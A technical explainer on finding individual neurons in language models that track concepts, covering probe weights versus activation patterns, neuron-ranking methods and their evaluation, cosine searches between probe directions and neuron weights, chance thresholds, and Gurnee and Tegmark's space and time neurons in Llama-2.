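For x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s and n each have variance 1, the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), so x₂, the neuron that only cancels noise, gets a value of 0. The same calculation turns the weights (1, 2) of the brain-imaging example into a pattern proportional to (1, 0).

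For a layer of Llama-2-70B, Σₓ would have 822 million entries, but Σₓw can be computed without it. Each entry of Σₓw is the covariance between one neuron's activation and the probe's output, so a program can run the probe on the data and accumulate one covariance per neuron.

For ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, the result is even simpler. If c is the list of covariances between each neuron and the label, the fitted weights are w = Σₓ⁻¹c, so Σₓw = c. The pattern is therefore just each neuron's covariance with the label, and nobody needs to train a probe to find it. When the label is yes or no, with a share p of positive examples, this covariance equals

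p(1 − p) × (average activation with the concept − average activation without it)

Because the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every neuron, correcting the coefficients of a least-squares probe in this way gives the same ranking as the mean difference. This helps explain why a rule as simple as the mean difference does well at finding single neurons.

Ridge regression lies between the two. With λ measured per training example, its weights are

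w = (Σₓ + λI)⁻¹c

When λ is zero, this is the least-squares solution. When λ is much larger than the entries of Σₓ, the matrix in brackets is close to λI, so w is close to c/λ, which points in the same direction as the pattern. In the two-neuron example, the weights change as follows.

| λ | Weight on x₁ (signal and noise) | Weight on x₂ (noise only) | Correlation of the output with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
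| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.092 | −0.009 | 0.74 |

As the penalty λ grows, the weight on the noise neuron shrinks from the same size as the other neuron's weight to a tenth of it. But the predictions also get worse, because the probe no longer cancels the noise. A researcher who chooses λ by predictive accuracy, as is usual, would choose a value near zero here and get the misleading weights.

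In the 64-channel simulation, the probe weights' correlation with the true pattern was 0.44 for logistic regression without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty, with the penalties tuned by cross-validation. The patterns calculated from these three sets of weights had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. Haufe and colleagues conclude that regularisation does not by itself make a probe's weights interpretable, and that sparse weights don't imply a sparse pattern.

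The correction can also mislead when the penalty is very strong. The ridge weights for λ = 9 give the noise neuron a tenth of the other neuron's weight, but multiplying them by Σₓ raises this to almost half. This happens because the probe's output now contains noise, so the noise neuron is correlated with the output. Haufe and colleagues stress that a pattern is only as good as the probe's estimate of the signal. It is safer to correct a probe that predicts well or to use each neuron's covariance with the label directly.

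The difference between the two vectors also matters for interventions. To increase a concept in the activations, it makes sense to add the pattern, since that is how the activations vary with the concept. Adding the reading vector would also change neurons that only cancel noise. This may partly explain why, in *Pretty Linear Liars*, interventions along the directions of unpenalised probes failed, while those along the directions of ridge probes tuned for interventions mostly worked. The latitude direction that Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2 is also a reading vector, and multiplying it by the covariance of the residual stream would give the pattern for latitude.

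A pattern can mislead too, because it includes every neuron that varies with the concept, even one that responds to something else correlated with it. For example, a neuron that tracks how cold a place is would show up in the pattern for latitude. The signs of a pattern's values can also be unreliable, so *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the absolute values when it applies the correction to classifiers trained on brain recordings.

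Finally, the pattern measures how strongly a neuron responds, not how reliably. In the simulation, the signal was equally strong in two groups of channels, but one group also contained the distractor. Covariance with the label was high in both groups, while correlation was much lower in the group with the distractor. Haufe and colleagues treat this as a fault of correlation because they want to know where a signal occurs. Someone searching for a neuron that tracks a concept may prefer correlation, since a neuron that mostly responds to something else is a poor candidate.

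### Separating the ranking from the probe

A common way to evaluate a ranking was to give a probe only the top k neurons and measure its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov argued that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, since a bad ranking can score higher than a good one if it is paired with a better probe.

They tested this on two multilingual transformers, M-BERT and XLM-R, using grammatical attributes such as tense, gender and number as labels. Nine languages, 13 attributes and three layers gave 156 usable combinations per model. Their "neurons" are the 768 numbers that represent a word at a layer's output, which are coordinates of the residual stream rather than neurons in the sense used here. Their criticism is of the evaluation method and applies to MLP neurons too, though the exact numbers might differ.

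They compared three ways of ranking the coordinates:

- The linear ranking uses the coefficients of an elastic-net probe, as in the work of Dalvi and colleagues.
- The Gaussian ranking assumes that each coordinate follows a bell curve within each class. It starts with the most informative coordinate and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the prediction.
- The probeless ranking, which they introduced, adds up the absolute differences between the class averages. With two classes, it is the mean difference.

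They tested each ranking in its normal order and in reverse, and added a random ranking, making seven in total. They then used each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier, on up to 150 coordinates.

In almost half of the combinations, every normal ranking beat the random one and every reversed ranking did worse than it, as expected. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of coordinates. In one group, the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear classifier did with its own best coordinates. In another, the Gaussian classifier did badly, apparently because few informative coordinates followed a bell curve. The linear classifier beat it there even with random or reversed rankings. A researcher who tested each ranking method only with its own classifier could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the rankings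 in either group.

Some of the Gaussian classifier's success came from memorisation. To measure this, Antverg and Belinkov gave each distinct word a random label and trained the classifiers to predict these labels, which they could do only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. Once the classifiers had enough coordinates, the linear one was more selective than the Gaussian one in every combination.

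Comparing rankings within the same classifier avoids the confusion. All three rankings proved useful, since the normal order generally beat a random one, and the random order beat the reverse. But for small sets of coordinates, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with the ranking from its own coefficients, which became better only as the number of coordinates grew. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar crossover in MLP neurons, where the coefficients were weakest at choosing a single neuron. The two studies differ on the mean-difference ranking, which usually did worse than the other two in Antverg and Belinkov's tests.

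### Encoded information and used information

Antverg and Belinkov also objected that accuracy measures what the activations encode, while researchers usually want to know what the model uses. Dalvi and colleagues had already seen signs that the two can differ. They compared the top neurons for part of speech with neurons chosen, without regard to grammar, for having close counterparts in separately trained models. Setting the part-of-speech neurons to zero damaged translation less than setting the other group to zero.

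To measure use, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top k coordinates of a word's representation and observed which word the model then predicted. They worked in English, Spanish and French. Setting coordinates to zero had surprisingly little effect. In most cases, they could remove about 400 of the 768 in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing the model's errors. They therefore moved each chosen coordinate towards the average for a different value of the attribute:

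h ← h + α(q′ − q)

Here h is the coordinate, q is its average for the word's actual attribute (such as present tense), and q′ is its average for the target attribute (such as past tense). The multiplier α was 8 for the top-ranked coordinate and decreased towards zero for lower-ranked ones.

A change counts as successful if the prediction is the same word with a different attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes", but not if it is a different word, such as "prepared". For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving the top 50 coordinates of the probeless ranking successfully changed 37% of predictions, with a total error rate of 49%. Setting the same 50 coordinates to zero produced no successful changes and an error rate of 1%.

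The table shows the share of successful changes in M-BERT's final layer, at the point where adding more coordinates stopped helping. The number of coordinates is in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

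Across the attributes and layers tested in M-BERT, the probeless ranking had the highest success rate in 19 of 24 cases, usually with fewer coordinates than the others. The Gaussian ranking, which had predicted so well with small sets of coordinates, was generally the weakest. In XLM-R, the linear and probeless rankings were roughly even. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but the two are not the same, and that the probeless ranking tends to select coordinates the model uses.

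This conclusion needs some caution because the intervention favours the probeless ranking. It changes each coordinate in proportion to the difference between the class averages, and when an attribute has two values, the probeless ranking selects exactly the coordinates where that difference is largest. For the same k, the probeless ranking therefore produces the largest total change to the representation. Some of its advantage could come from this larger change rather than from a better choice of coordinates. A fairer test would keep the total change the same size for every ranking. The gap between the linear and Gaussian rankings is less vulnerable to this problem, although the linear ranking usually overlaps more with the probeless one and so may also benefit.

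### What optimal sparse probing resolves

Gurnee and colleagues presented sparse probing partly as a reply to these criticisms. If optimal sparse probing runs to completion, no other group of k neurons can score higher on the same measure, so a poor ranking cannot explain a low score. Small probes also have little capacity to memorise. A probe on one neuron has only a weight and a threshold, so it can't easily fit arbitrary labels for thousands of words.

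The guarantee of optimality covers only the neurons that passed the prefilter, and it does not hold if the program runs out of time. It also applies only to one loss function on the training data, with a ridge penalty that often had to be high for the program to finish quickly. This is why the optimal method could score slightly below the L1 coefficients at k = 8.

When many groups of neurons are nearly as good as the best one, proving that one group is slightly better than another is weak evidence about which neurons the model relies on. Eight neurons chosen at random reached an F1 score of 0.755, and the five real rules were within 0.02 of each other at k = 8.

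Even an optimal group of neurons can include one that only cancels noise. In the example of x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, the optimal pair is x₁ and x₂, although x₂ carries no signal. A probe with k = 1 avoids this problem, because a neuron can predict the concept alone only if its activation varies with the concept. To find candidates, it is therefore better to score neurons one at a time and keep the best few than to take the members of the best group.

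Even then, the result depends on the examples. Gurnee and colleagues describe a search for a neuron that responds to politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for political content in general. If the other examples are random words, the probe may find a neuron that responds to any person. Precision and recall can help reveal these mismatches. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron is polysemantic or responds to something broader than the label, while high precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower.

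It remains unclear whether the model uses the neurons that a probe ranks highly. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a sparse probe's limited capacity makes it a more reliable sign that the model represents a feature explicitly and uses it later. But when they ablated individual neurons that predicted facts about people, such as gender or occupation, the model's ability to classify those people hardly changed. They suggest that earlier layers may already have computed the fact and these neurons only respond to it, or that other neurons with the same function may compensate for the loss.

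## Comparing a probe direction with the weights of every neuron

The weight search compares each neuron's weights with a probe direction in the residual stream, instead of ranking neurons by probe coefficients. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose input or output weights had a high cosine similarity with their latitude, longitude and time directions. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

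The search can only work if neurons' weights tend to lie along directions that carry recognisable concepts. *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) tested this in GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model, using 12 properties such as whether a token repeats an earlier one. For each property, Kearney projected the stream onto several sets of directions and found the single direction that best separated 5,000 examples with the property from 5,000 without it. Neurons' input weights did best for the vast majority of properties. At one point early in the model, the best input weight vector identified repeated tokens with 94% accuracy, compared with 92% for the best output weight vector and 63% for the best coordinate of the stream.

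GPT-2 Medium has four neurons per layer for every coordinate, so the neurons had more chances to produce a good match. That can't explain the neurons' lead over the output vectors, because there are as many output vectors as neurons. The gaps were also much smaller for some properties. For tokens third from the end of a sentence, the figures at the same point were 62%, 60% and 59%.

### The steps of the search

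1. Train a linear probe on the residual stream as it leaves layer L, and divide the probe's weight vector by its length. The result is the probe direction, p.
2. For every neuron after layer L, multiply the input weights by the scale of the normalisation step in front of the neuron.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between p and these adjusted input weights. Neurons with large values are possible readers of the direction.
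4. For every neuron up to and including layer L, compute the cosine similarity between p and the output weights. Neurons with large values are possible writers.
5. Sort each list by absolute value and record the signs.
6. Test the neurons at the top of both lists.

The probe's layer, L, determines which neurons can be listed as writers and which as readers. In Gurnee and Tegmark's models, probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A probe from around that point has many layers of possible writers before it and of possible readers after it.

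A probe on the final layer can only find neurons that write the concept to the residual stream, not neurons that read it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used such a probe to look for neurons that promote toxic language in GPT-2 Medium. They trained it on 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic, averaging the residual stream over all the tokens of each comment, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out comments. They then selected the 128 neurons, out of 98,304, whose output weights had the highest cosine similarity with the probe direction. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to four models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Later layers seemed to matter most for toxicity, but they noted that this could be partly because their probes came from the final layer.

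The second step is necessary because a neuron reads the stream only after a normalisation layer has rescaled it. In Llama models, this layer divides the stream vector x by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale g. The neuron's input is therefore

w_in · (g ⊙ x) / rms(x) = (g ⊙ w_in) · x / rms(x)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The vector to compare with p is g ⊙ w_in. Leaving out g can change the result a good deal. For example, if p and w_in are both (0.6, 0.8) and g is (1, 0.1), the adjusted weights are (0.6, 0.08) and the cosine falls from 1 to 0.70. GPT-2 models also subtract the average coordinate from x, which has the same effect as subtracting the average entry from the adjusted weights. Output weights usually need no adjustment because the neuron adds them to the stream directly. Gemma 2 is an exception, since it also normalises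 what each MLP layer adds.

The probe also needs adjusting if the researcher standardised the activations before fitting it. They should then divide each coefficient by the standard deviation of its coordinate, so that p applies to the unstandardised stream.

Sorting by absolute value keeps neurons that point opposite to the probe direction. An ordinary neuron with a cosine of −0.3 to the latitude direction responds more strongly to southern places, so it is as good a candidate as one with +0.3. Lee and colleagues took only the highest positive cosines. Yang and colleagues looked at the most negative ones and found output vectors that, once reversed, were closest to swear words.

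The sign of an output cosine alone doesn't show which way a neuron pushes, because activations can be negative. A neuron whose output vector points towards toxicity pushes the residual stream away from toxicity when its activation is negative. Yang and colleagues found negative activations in about half of the neurons of their three larger models and in 87% of those in GPT-2 Medium. These were mostly small values, which smooth functions such as Swish produce for negative inputs.

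### How stable the direction is, and how many matches to keep

A search cannot be more reliable than the probe direction it uses. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) compared probes trained on different image sets that were meant to capture the same concept. The two probes for an object's orientation had a cosine similarity of at most 0.20 in every model, and neither could distinguish the orientations well. Training a probe on each half of the data and comparing the two directions is therefore a sensible check. If the directions differ, their lists of matching neurons will probably differ too.

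The direction can also be computed from averages, without training a probe. *NEAT* (2025) averages the final layer's activations over examples of the concept, then scores neurons by turning them off. A plain average also includes whatever is common to all text, so a difference between two averages is a better direction for a weight search. Yang and colleagues tried a very simple version, subtracting the average embedding of five polite words from that of five swear words. They used either this direction or the probe direction to decide how to adjust each neuron's activation. Both reduced toxicity at every reported setting, but the probe direction reduced it more in all 12 comparisons.

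How many matches to keep is partly a matter of judgement. Lee and colleagues reported similar results with cut-offs other than 128. Yang and colleagues kept 256 because most of their models were larger. They also tried a stricter rule, which kept a neuron only if a language model judged at least one of the ten tokens nearest to the neuron's output vector to be toxic. This left 59 neurons in GPT-2 Medium but only 7 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3 in Gemma-2-2B. A fixed number of matches can therefore include many neurons with no obvious connection to the concept.

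A similar problem appears in image models. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) automatically labeled neurons with concepts, then examined the final layer of the image classifier ResNet-50. The largest weights connected neurons to classes with very similar concepts, but weights further down the ranking were nearly useless as a guide to similarity. Over all 2 million weights, the correlation between the size of a weight and the similarity of the concepts was only 0.12.

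### Gated neurons

Most new open models use gated neurons. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among them. The search has to compare p with each neuron's gate, up and output vectors separately, because a match means something different for each vector.

If the gate vector matches p, Swish lets high values of the concept through and mostly blocks low ones. If the up vector matches p, the activation is proportional to the concept whenever the gate is open, so it can carry the full range of a quantity such as latitude, with positive values for northern places and negative values for southern ones.

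The signs of the up and output cosines matter mainly in combination. When the gate is open and both vectors match p up to sign, the neuron increases the amount of the concept already in the stream if the two cosines have the same sign, and reduces it if their signs differ.

Gerstner and Schütze measured the cosines between each neuron's gate, up and output vectors in 12 models, which took less than a minute per model. They counted a cosine as clearly different from zero if it was above 0.5 or below −0.5. By this standard, a quarter of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B write along a direction they also read, and the share rises to half in layers 7 to 11. In more than 80% of these neurons, the output vector points the same way as the up vector but not the gate vector. Gerstner and Schütze call this conditional enrichment, because the neuron strengthens a direction only when the gate also detects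 something else. In every model, the typical cosine between up and output vectors was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last few, where neurons tend to weaken the directions they read.

A neuron that reads latitude will often write something close to latitude too, so it is worth computing output cosines for neurons after layer L and input cosines for those before it. The output cosine of a neuron that reads the concept suggests whether the neuron strengthens the concept, removes it or uses it to produce something different.

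Gate and up vectors at right angles to each other can still detect related things. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron with these two reading vectors has a strong positive activation only if both coordinates are positive, so it detects (1, 1) more precisely than a neuron that checks one coordinate. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. In one neuron of the open model OLMo-7B, the four tokens closest to each of the three weight vectors were all related to the Philippines, although the gate vector was not very similar to the other two.

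Double checking splits a match between two vectors, so a search that looks at each cosine alone can underrate the neuron. A combined score fixes this. If c_g and c_u are the cosines of p with the gate and up vectors, and c_gu is the cosine between those two vectors, then

R² = (c_g² + c_u² − 2c_g c_u c_gu) / (1 − c_gu²)

is the share of p's squared length that lies in the plane of the two reading vectors. It is the formula for the variance explained by a pair of neurons, with cosines in place of correlations. In the example, each cosine is 0.71 and R² is 1. But R² is also 1 for a neuron whose gate matches p perfectly and whose up vector reads something unrelated. That neuron's activation depends on both things, so the separate cosines are still needed to interpret a high score.

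Gerstner and Schütze caution against assuming that similar weights have similar meanings. A neuron may read a direction for Ireland and write a nearby one for Dublin, and the cosine between the two directions would not distinguish this neuron from one that repeats its input.

### Starting from a probe on neurons

Sometimes the probe was trained on the neurons of layer L, as in sparse probing, so its weight vector v has one entry per neuron. This vector can't be compared directly with a later neuron's input weights, which have one entry per coordinate of the stream. The output weights of layer L can map v into the stream, where the two can be compared.

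Let W_out be the matrix whose columns are the output vectors of layer L's neurons, and let a be the list of their activations. The layer adds W_out a to the stream. The part of a later neuron's input that comes from this layer is then

w_in · (W_out a) = (W_outᵀ w_in) · a

so the later neuron has its own set of weights on layer L's neurons, u = W_outᵀ w_in. (Here w_in already includes the normalisation scale.) The dot product of these weights with the probe's is

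v · u = v · (W_outᵀ w_in) = (W_out v) · w_in

The vector W_out v is the sum of the neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's probe coefficient. It is a direction in the stream and only has to be computed once. Each later neuron's score is the dot product of this direction with that neuron's input weights. If the probe is on a single neuron, the score reduces to the dot product of that neuron's output vector with the later neuron's input weights.

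Dividing this by the lengths of v and u gives a more useful cosine than dividing by the lengths of W_out v and w_in. Suppose layer L has two neurons with output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 3), and the probe adds their activations, so v = (1, 1) and W_out v = (1, 3). A later neuron with input weights (1, 3) has a cosine of 1 with W_out v, but it receives a₁ + 9a₂, which is mostly the second activation. A neuron with input weights (3, 1) has a cosine of only 0.6 with W_out v, but it receives 3a₁ + 3a₂, exactly three times the probe's output. The cosine between v and u is 0.78 for the first neuron and 1 for the second, so it correctly ranks the second higher.

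Connections between neurons in different layers may be weaker than expected. Kearney compared every neuron's output vector with every neuron's input vector in GPT-2 Medium and in GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. For most layers, the best matches were within the same layer, often between a neuron's output vector and its own input vector, rather than in the next few layers as Kearney had expected. Matches within a layer can't carry information from one neuron to another, because every neuron in a layer reads the residual stream before any of them writes to it. The search should therefore score only neurons in later layers as possible readers.

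### Cosine, dot product and covariance

Cosine similarity does not depend on the length of a neuron's weight vector, but the dot product does, so the two can rank neurons differently. For example, suppose the stream has three dimensions and the probe direction is p = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Neuron A has input weights (0.3, 0.4, 0), a short vector that points exactly along p. Neuron B has input weights (5, 0, 0), a long vector that is nonzero only in the first coordinate. A has the higher cosine similarity (1 versus 0.6), but B has the higher dot product (3 versus 0.5).

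The length of a neuron's weight vector is a poor guide for ranking neurons because it can often change without affecting what the neuron does. If a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias are doubled and its output weights are halved, the neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream. The up and output vectors of a gated neuron can be rescaled in the same way. This arbitrary scaling changes a dot product with the probe direction but not the cosine.

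Length does matter for how much a neuron writes, but only in combination with its activation. The amount that a neuron adds along the probe direction is

contribution = a × (w_out · p)

and this is unaffected by the trade. Yang and colleagues used the change in this quantity to study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. DPO lowered the contribution of 52–58% of all neurons towards toxicity and raised that of the rest. When they gave the 256 neurons with the highest cosines their post-DPO activations, this reproduced only 2.5–24% of DPO's effect on toxicity, depending on the model. The best matches by cosine were therefore not the main route by which DPO worked. A researcher who wants to know which neurons push a model towards a concept should rank writers by their measured contributions as well.

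The cosine and dot product between a neuron's input weights and the probe direction p don't account for how the residual stream varies. A neuron's weights can point close to p while its input barely tracks the probe's output, if the activations vary mostly along the part of p that the weights lack. Calculating the correlation between the neuron's input and the probe's output addresses this.

Let C be the covariance matrix of the stream's activations. The probe's output is p · x and the neuron's input is w · x, both weighted sums of the same coordinates. The covariance of two such sums is the sum of pᵢwⱼCᵢⱼ over all pairs of coordinates, or pᵀCw. Their variances are pᵀCp and wᵀCw in the same way, so the correlation is

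corr = pᵀCw / √(pᵀCp × wᵀCw)

If the activations vary equally in every direction, C is a multiple of the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the cosine. In real models they vary very unequally. Suppose the first coordinate has a variance of 100, the other two have a variance of 1, and none of them are correlated. Then pᵀCp = 0.36 × 100 + 0.64 × 1 = 36.64. For neuron B, pᵀCw is 0.6 × 100 × 5 = 300 and wᵀCw is 2,500, so

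corr = 300 / √(36.64 × 2,500) = 0.99

A neuron D with weights (0, 0.8, 0) has a cosine of 0.8 with p, higher than B's. But pᵀCw and wᵀCw are both only 0.64, so its correlation is 0.64 / √(36.64 × 0.64) = 0.13.

| Neuron | Input weights | Cosine | Dot product | Correlation with the probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | (5, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.99 |
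| D | (0, 0.8, 0) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

The probe gives more weight to the second coordinate, but nearly all the variation in its output comes from the first. Of B and D, only B reads the first coordinate.

The correlation is the better score for predicting which neurons will respond to the concept on the texts being studied. It makes the biggest difference when a few directions of the stream vary far more than the others. It also takes little compute because, as with the activation pattern, a program never needs to build the full covariance matrix. Gurnee and Tegmark did something similar after their cosine search. They projected their saved activations onto the weights of the best-matching neurons and compared the results with the true places and dates.

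However, the correlation depends on the dataset. If the second coordinate had a variance of 100 and the first a variance of 1, B's correlation would drop to 0.07 and D's would rise to almost 1. Like the activation pattern, the correlation can also favour a neuron that responds to something merely correlated with the concept. The cosine depends on the choice of texts only through their influence on the probe. A neuron that scores well on both measures is a stronger candidate than one that scores well on only one.

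### How large a cosine chance can produce

A search over hundreds of thousands of neurons will find some that match any direction slightly, so a cosine needs to be compared with what chance would produce. If a neuron's weights pointed in a random direction in d dimensions, their cosine with p would average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. This is 0.016 for Llama-2-7B, where d is 4,096. The probability that a random cosine exceeds t in absolute value is at most about 2 × exp(−dt²/2). Among N neurons, the largest should therefore be near the value of t at which N times this probability equals 1, which is

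t ≈ √(2 ln(2N) / d)

For the 352,256 neurons of Llama-2-7B, this gives a threshold of √(26.9 / 4,096), or 0.081. For Llama-2-70B, with 2,293,760 neurons and 8,192 dimensions, the threshold is 0.06. It is lower for the bigger model because the number of dimensions matters much more than the number of neurons. Searching all three vectors of each neuron in Llama-2-7B raises the threshold only to 0.084. In GPT-2 Medium, which has just 1,024 dimensions, the threshold is 0.15.

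A neuron can exceed the cosine threshold without closely matching p. If its cosine with p is 0.1, only 1% of the squared length of its weight vector lies along p, and the search provides no information about the other 99%. *What Linear Probes Miss* (Heo, Seo and Yoo, 2026), a study that classifies whole models from their weights, makes the general point that multiplying a weight matrix by a set of probe vectors gives the same result for any two matrices that differ only at right angles to those vectors.

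The formula also assumes that weights point in random directions, which they do not. In OLMo-7B, 45% of neurons have an output vector whose cosine with their own gate or up vector exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. For random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.5 would be 32 standard deviations from zero. Gerstner and Schütze also found that neurons form clusters when plotted by these cosines.

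If the weights and the probe direction both lie mostly in the same part of the stream, their cosines will be larger than the formula predicts, even when they have no concept in common. For example, if the vectors in Llama-2-7B effectively occupied only 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, the threshold would double to 0.16. This is especially likely to affect a trained probe because ridge regression builds the probe's weights entirely from the activation vectors in its training data, and the model's training fits neurons' input weights to similar activations.

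Probes with shuffled labels provide a better baseline. The researcher randomly reassigns the true latitudes among the places, fits a new probe on the same activations, runs the weight search and records the largest cosine. After many repetitions, a match with the real probe is convincing if its cosine exceeds nearly all of the recorded values. This takes little computing because the matrix (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀ in the ridge formula does not depend on the labels, so a thousand shuffled copies only add a thousand columns to Y. The penalty λ should stay the same as for the real probe, because it affects the probe's direction.

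Even a baseline of probes trained on random labels can be too easy to beat. When the penalty is small, these probes lie mostly along directions in which the activations barely vary, while a real concept may lie along directions with more variation. A stricter control is to shuffle latitudes between whole countries, so that, for example, every place in Peru gets a latitude from Norway. These probes still reflect real differences between countries, so a neuron that merely responds to certain countries may also match some of them. Another option is to train probes for unrelated properties, such as the length of a place's name.

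Searches for combinations of directions need their own baseline. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) tried to explain neurons in GPT-2's first layer as sums of word vectors. For each neuron, a program added the most similar words one at a time as long as the cosine between the sum and the neuron's input weights increased. It discarded words with a cosine below 0.05 and most of those below 0.1. For one neuron, the final sum had a cosine of 0.69 with the input weights.

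That cosine alone is weak evidence, because each word is chosen for its fit. In 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the sum of the 100 best matches among 50,000 random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.75 with the target vector. The result would be more convincing if the chosen words clearly had something in common, such as being variants of "the".

### What the search misses

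A concept's direction may change between layers. Kearney found neurons that read a direction and write its opposite, which cancels what earlier layers wrote. The information may survive along a different direction, and comparing neurons with the old probe would then miss the ones that read it. The simplest solution is to train a probe at every layer, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, and compare each neuron with the probe for the stream it reads.

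Attention causes a related problem. When an attention head moves information from one token to another, it multiplies the source vector by a fixed matrix M, so a neuron at the later token may read Mp instead of p. In a sentence about Oslo, for example, the model could represent the city's latitude along p at the word "Oslo" and along a different direction at the end of the sentence. Researchers can also compare neurons with Mp for every head. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, and testing that many directions raises the chance threshold from 0.08 to about 0.10.

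Attention layers can also carry a concept, which a search of MLP neurons will miss. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) measured how much each component's activations changed between toxic and non-toxic text. In TinyLlama, a small open model, the differences were large in both attention and MLP layers near the start of the model, so attention seems to have been involved. Editing the MLP layers reduced detected toxicity by 6.4 percentage points, while editing attention alone sometimes increased it.

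The search also ignores thresholds. Suppose the stream holds latitude on a scale from −1 at the South Pole to 1 at the North Pole. A neuron that computes ReLU(latitude − 0.7) is active only in the far north, and one that computes ReLU(latitude − 2) is never active. Both neurons' input weights match the latitude direction perfectly. Llama's neurons have no bias term, but a gate that stays closed on place names also keeps a neuron inactive on them.

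Finally, a neuron may compute the concept from other inputs. A neuron for Canadian places could combine a signal for North America with one for high latitude, and be active only when both are strong. Its input weights would point between those two directions and needn't match a probe for Canada, especially if no direction for Canada exists before the neuron's layer. Comparing its output weights with a probe trained after that layer might still find the neuron. This is common, since more than half of the neurons in OLMo-7B have an output vector that is not clearly aligned with either of their reading vectors. The input weights of such a neuron show what it combines and the output weights show what it contributes, but neither shows when it is active.

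## What the weight search found in Llama-2, Othello-GPT and Llama 3.1

Gurnee and Tegmark turned to neurons because their probes could not show whether Llama-2 uses what it represents about space and time. They found single neurons whose weights predict where a place is or when a song came out, and changing the activation of one of them changed the decade the model predicted. It is less clear whether these neurons track coordinates and dates or only broad regions and periods. Later studies ran similar searches on Llama 3.1 and on a small model that plays Othello.

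### Six datasets of places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark trained separate probes on six datasets. The dataset of world places comes from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and excludes places whose articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, with at most 350 per decade. The songs, films and books date from 1950 to 2020, and the headlines appeared in the New York Times between 2010 and 2020.

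| Dataset | Names | Property predicted | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
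| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

These scores are for ridge probes on the last token of each name, at 60% of the model's depth, tested on held-out names. Nonlinear probes never raised R² by more than 0.02. This helps the weight search, because a neuron, like a linear probe, begins by taking a dot product with the residual stream.

They also checked whether the same direction works for different types of entity. A latitude probe might add together one direction for cities and another for lakes, which would make a neuron that matched the probe hard to interpret. When they withheld one type of place from the probe's training data, the average error on that type for the 70B model rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, on the scale where random guessing scores 0.5. The error for release dates rose more, from 0.159 to 0.271, but the probes still put the dates in roughly the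 right order, so part of the error may be a constant offset between, for example, books and songs.

### The matching neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark then used these probes for their weight search. They do not give the cosines, a threshold or the number of neurons that passed it in the text, or say whether "input weights" means the gate vector, the up vector or both. This makes it hard to compare the matches with the cosine of about 0.08 that chance could produce in Llama-2-7B. The models, data and code are public, so other researchers could recompute the cosines.

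The neuron they studied most closely is L19.3610, neuron 3,610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B. They report that its correlation with the release dates of songs, films and books is 0.77, and that the best-matching neurons were sensitive to every type of entity in the datasets.

However, they measured this sensitivity by projecting the saved residual-stream activations onto the neurons' weights, not by recording the neurons' own activations. Suppose a neuron's up vector matches the release-date direction, and the projection runs from −1 for the oldest songs to 1 for the newest. If the gate's input to Swish is 2 on every song, Swish gives 1.76 and the neuron's activation runs from −1.76 to 1.76. If the input is −5, Swish gives −0.03 and the activation stays close to zero for every song. The projection is the same in both cases. If the match was with a neuron's output weights, the projection is even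 less informative about its activation, because a neuron can have output weights that match the direction and never be active on a song title.

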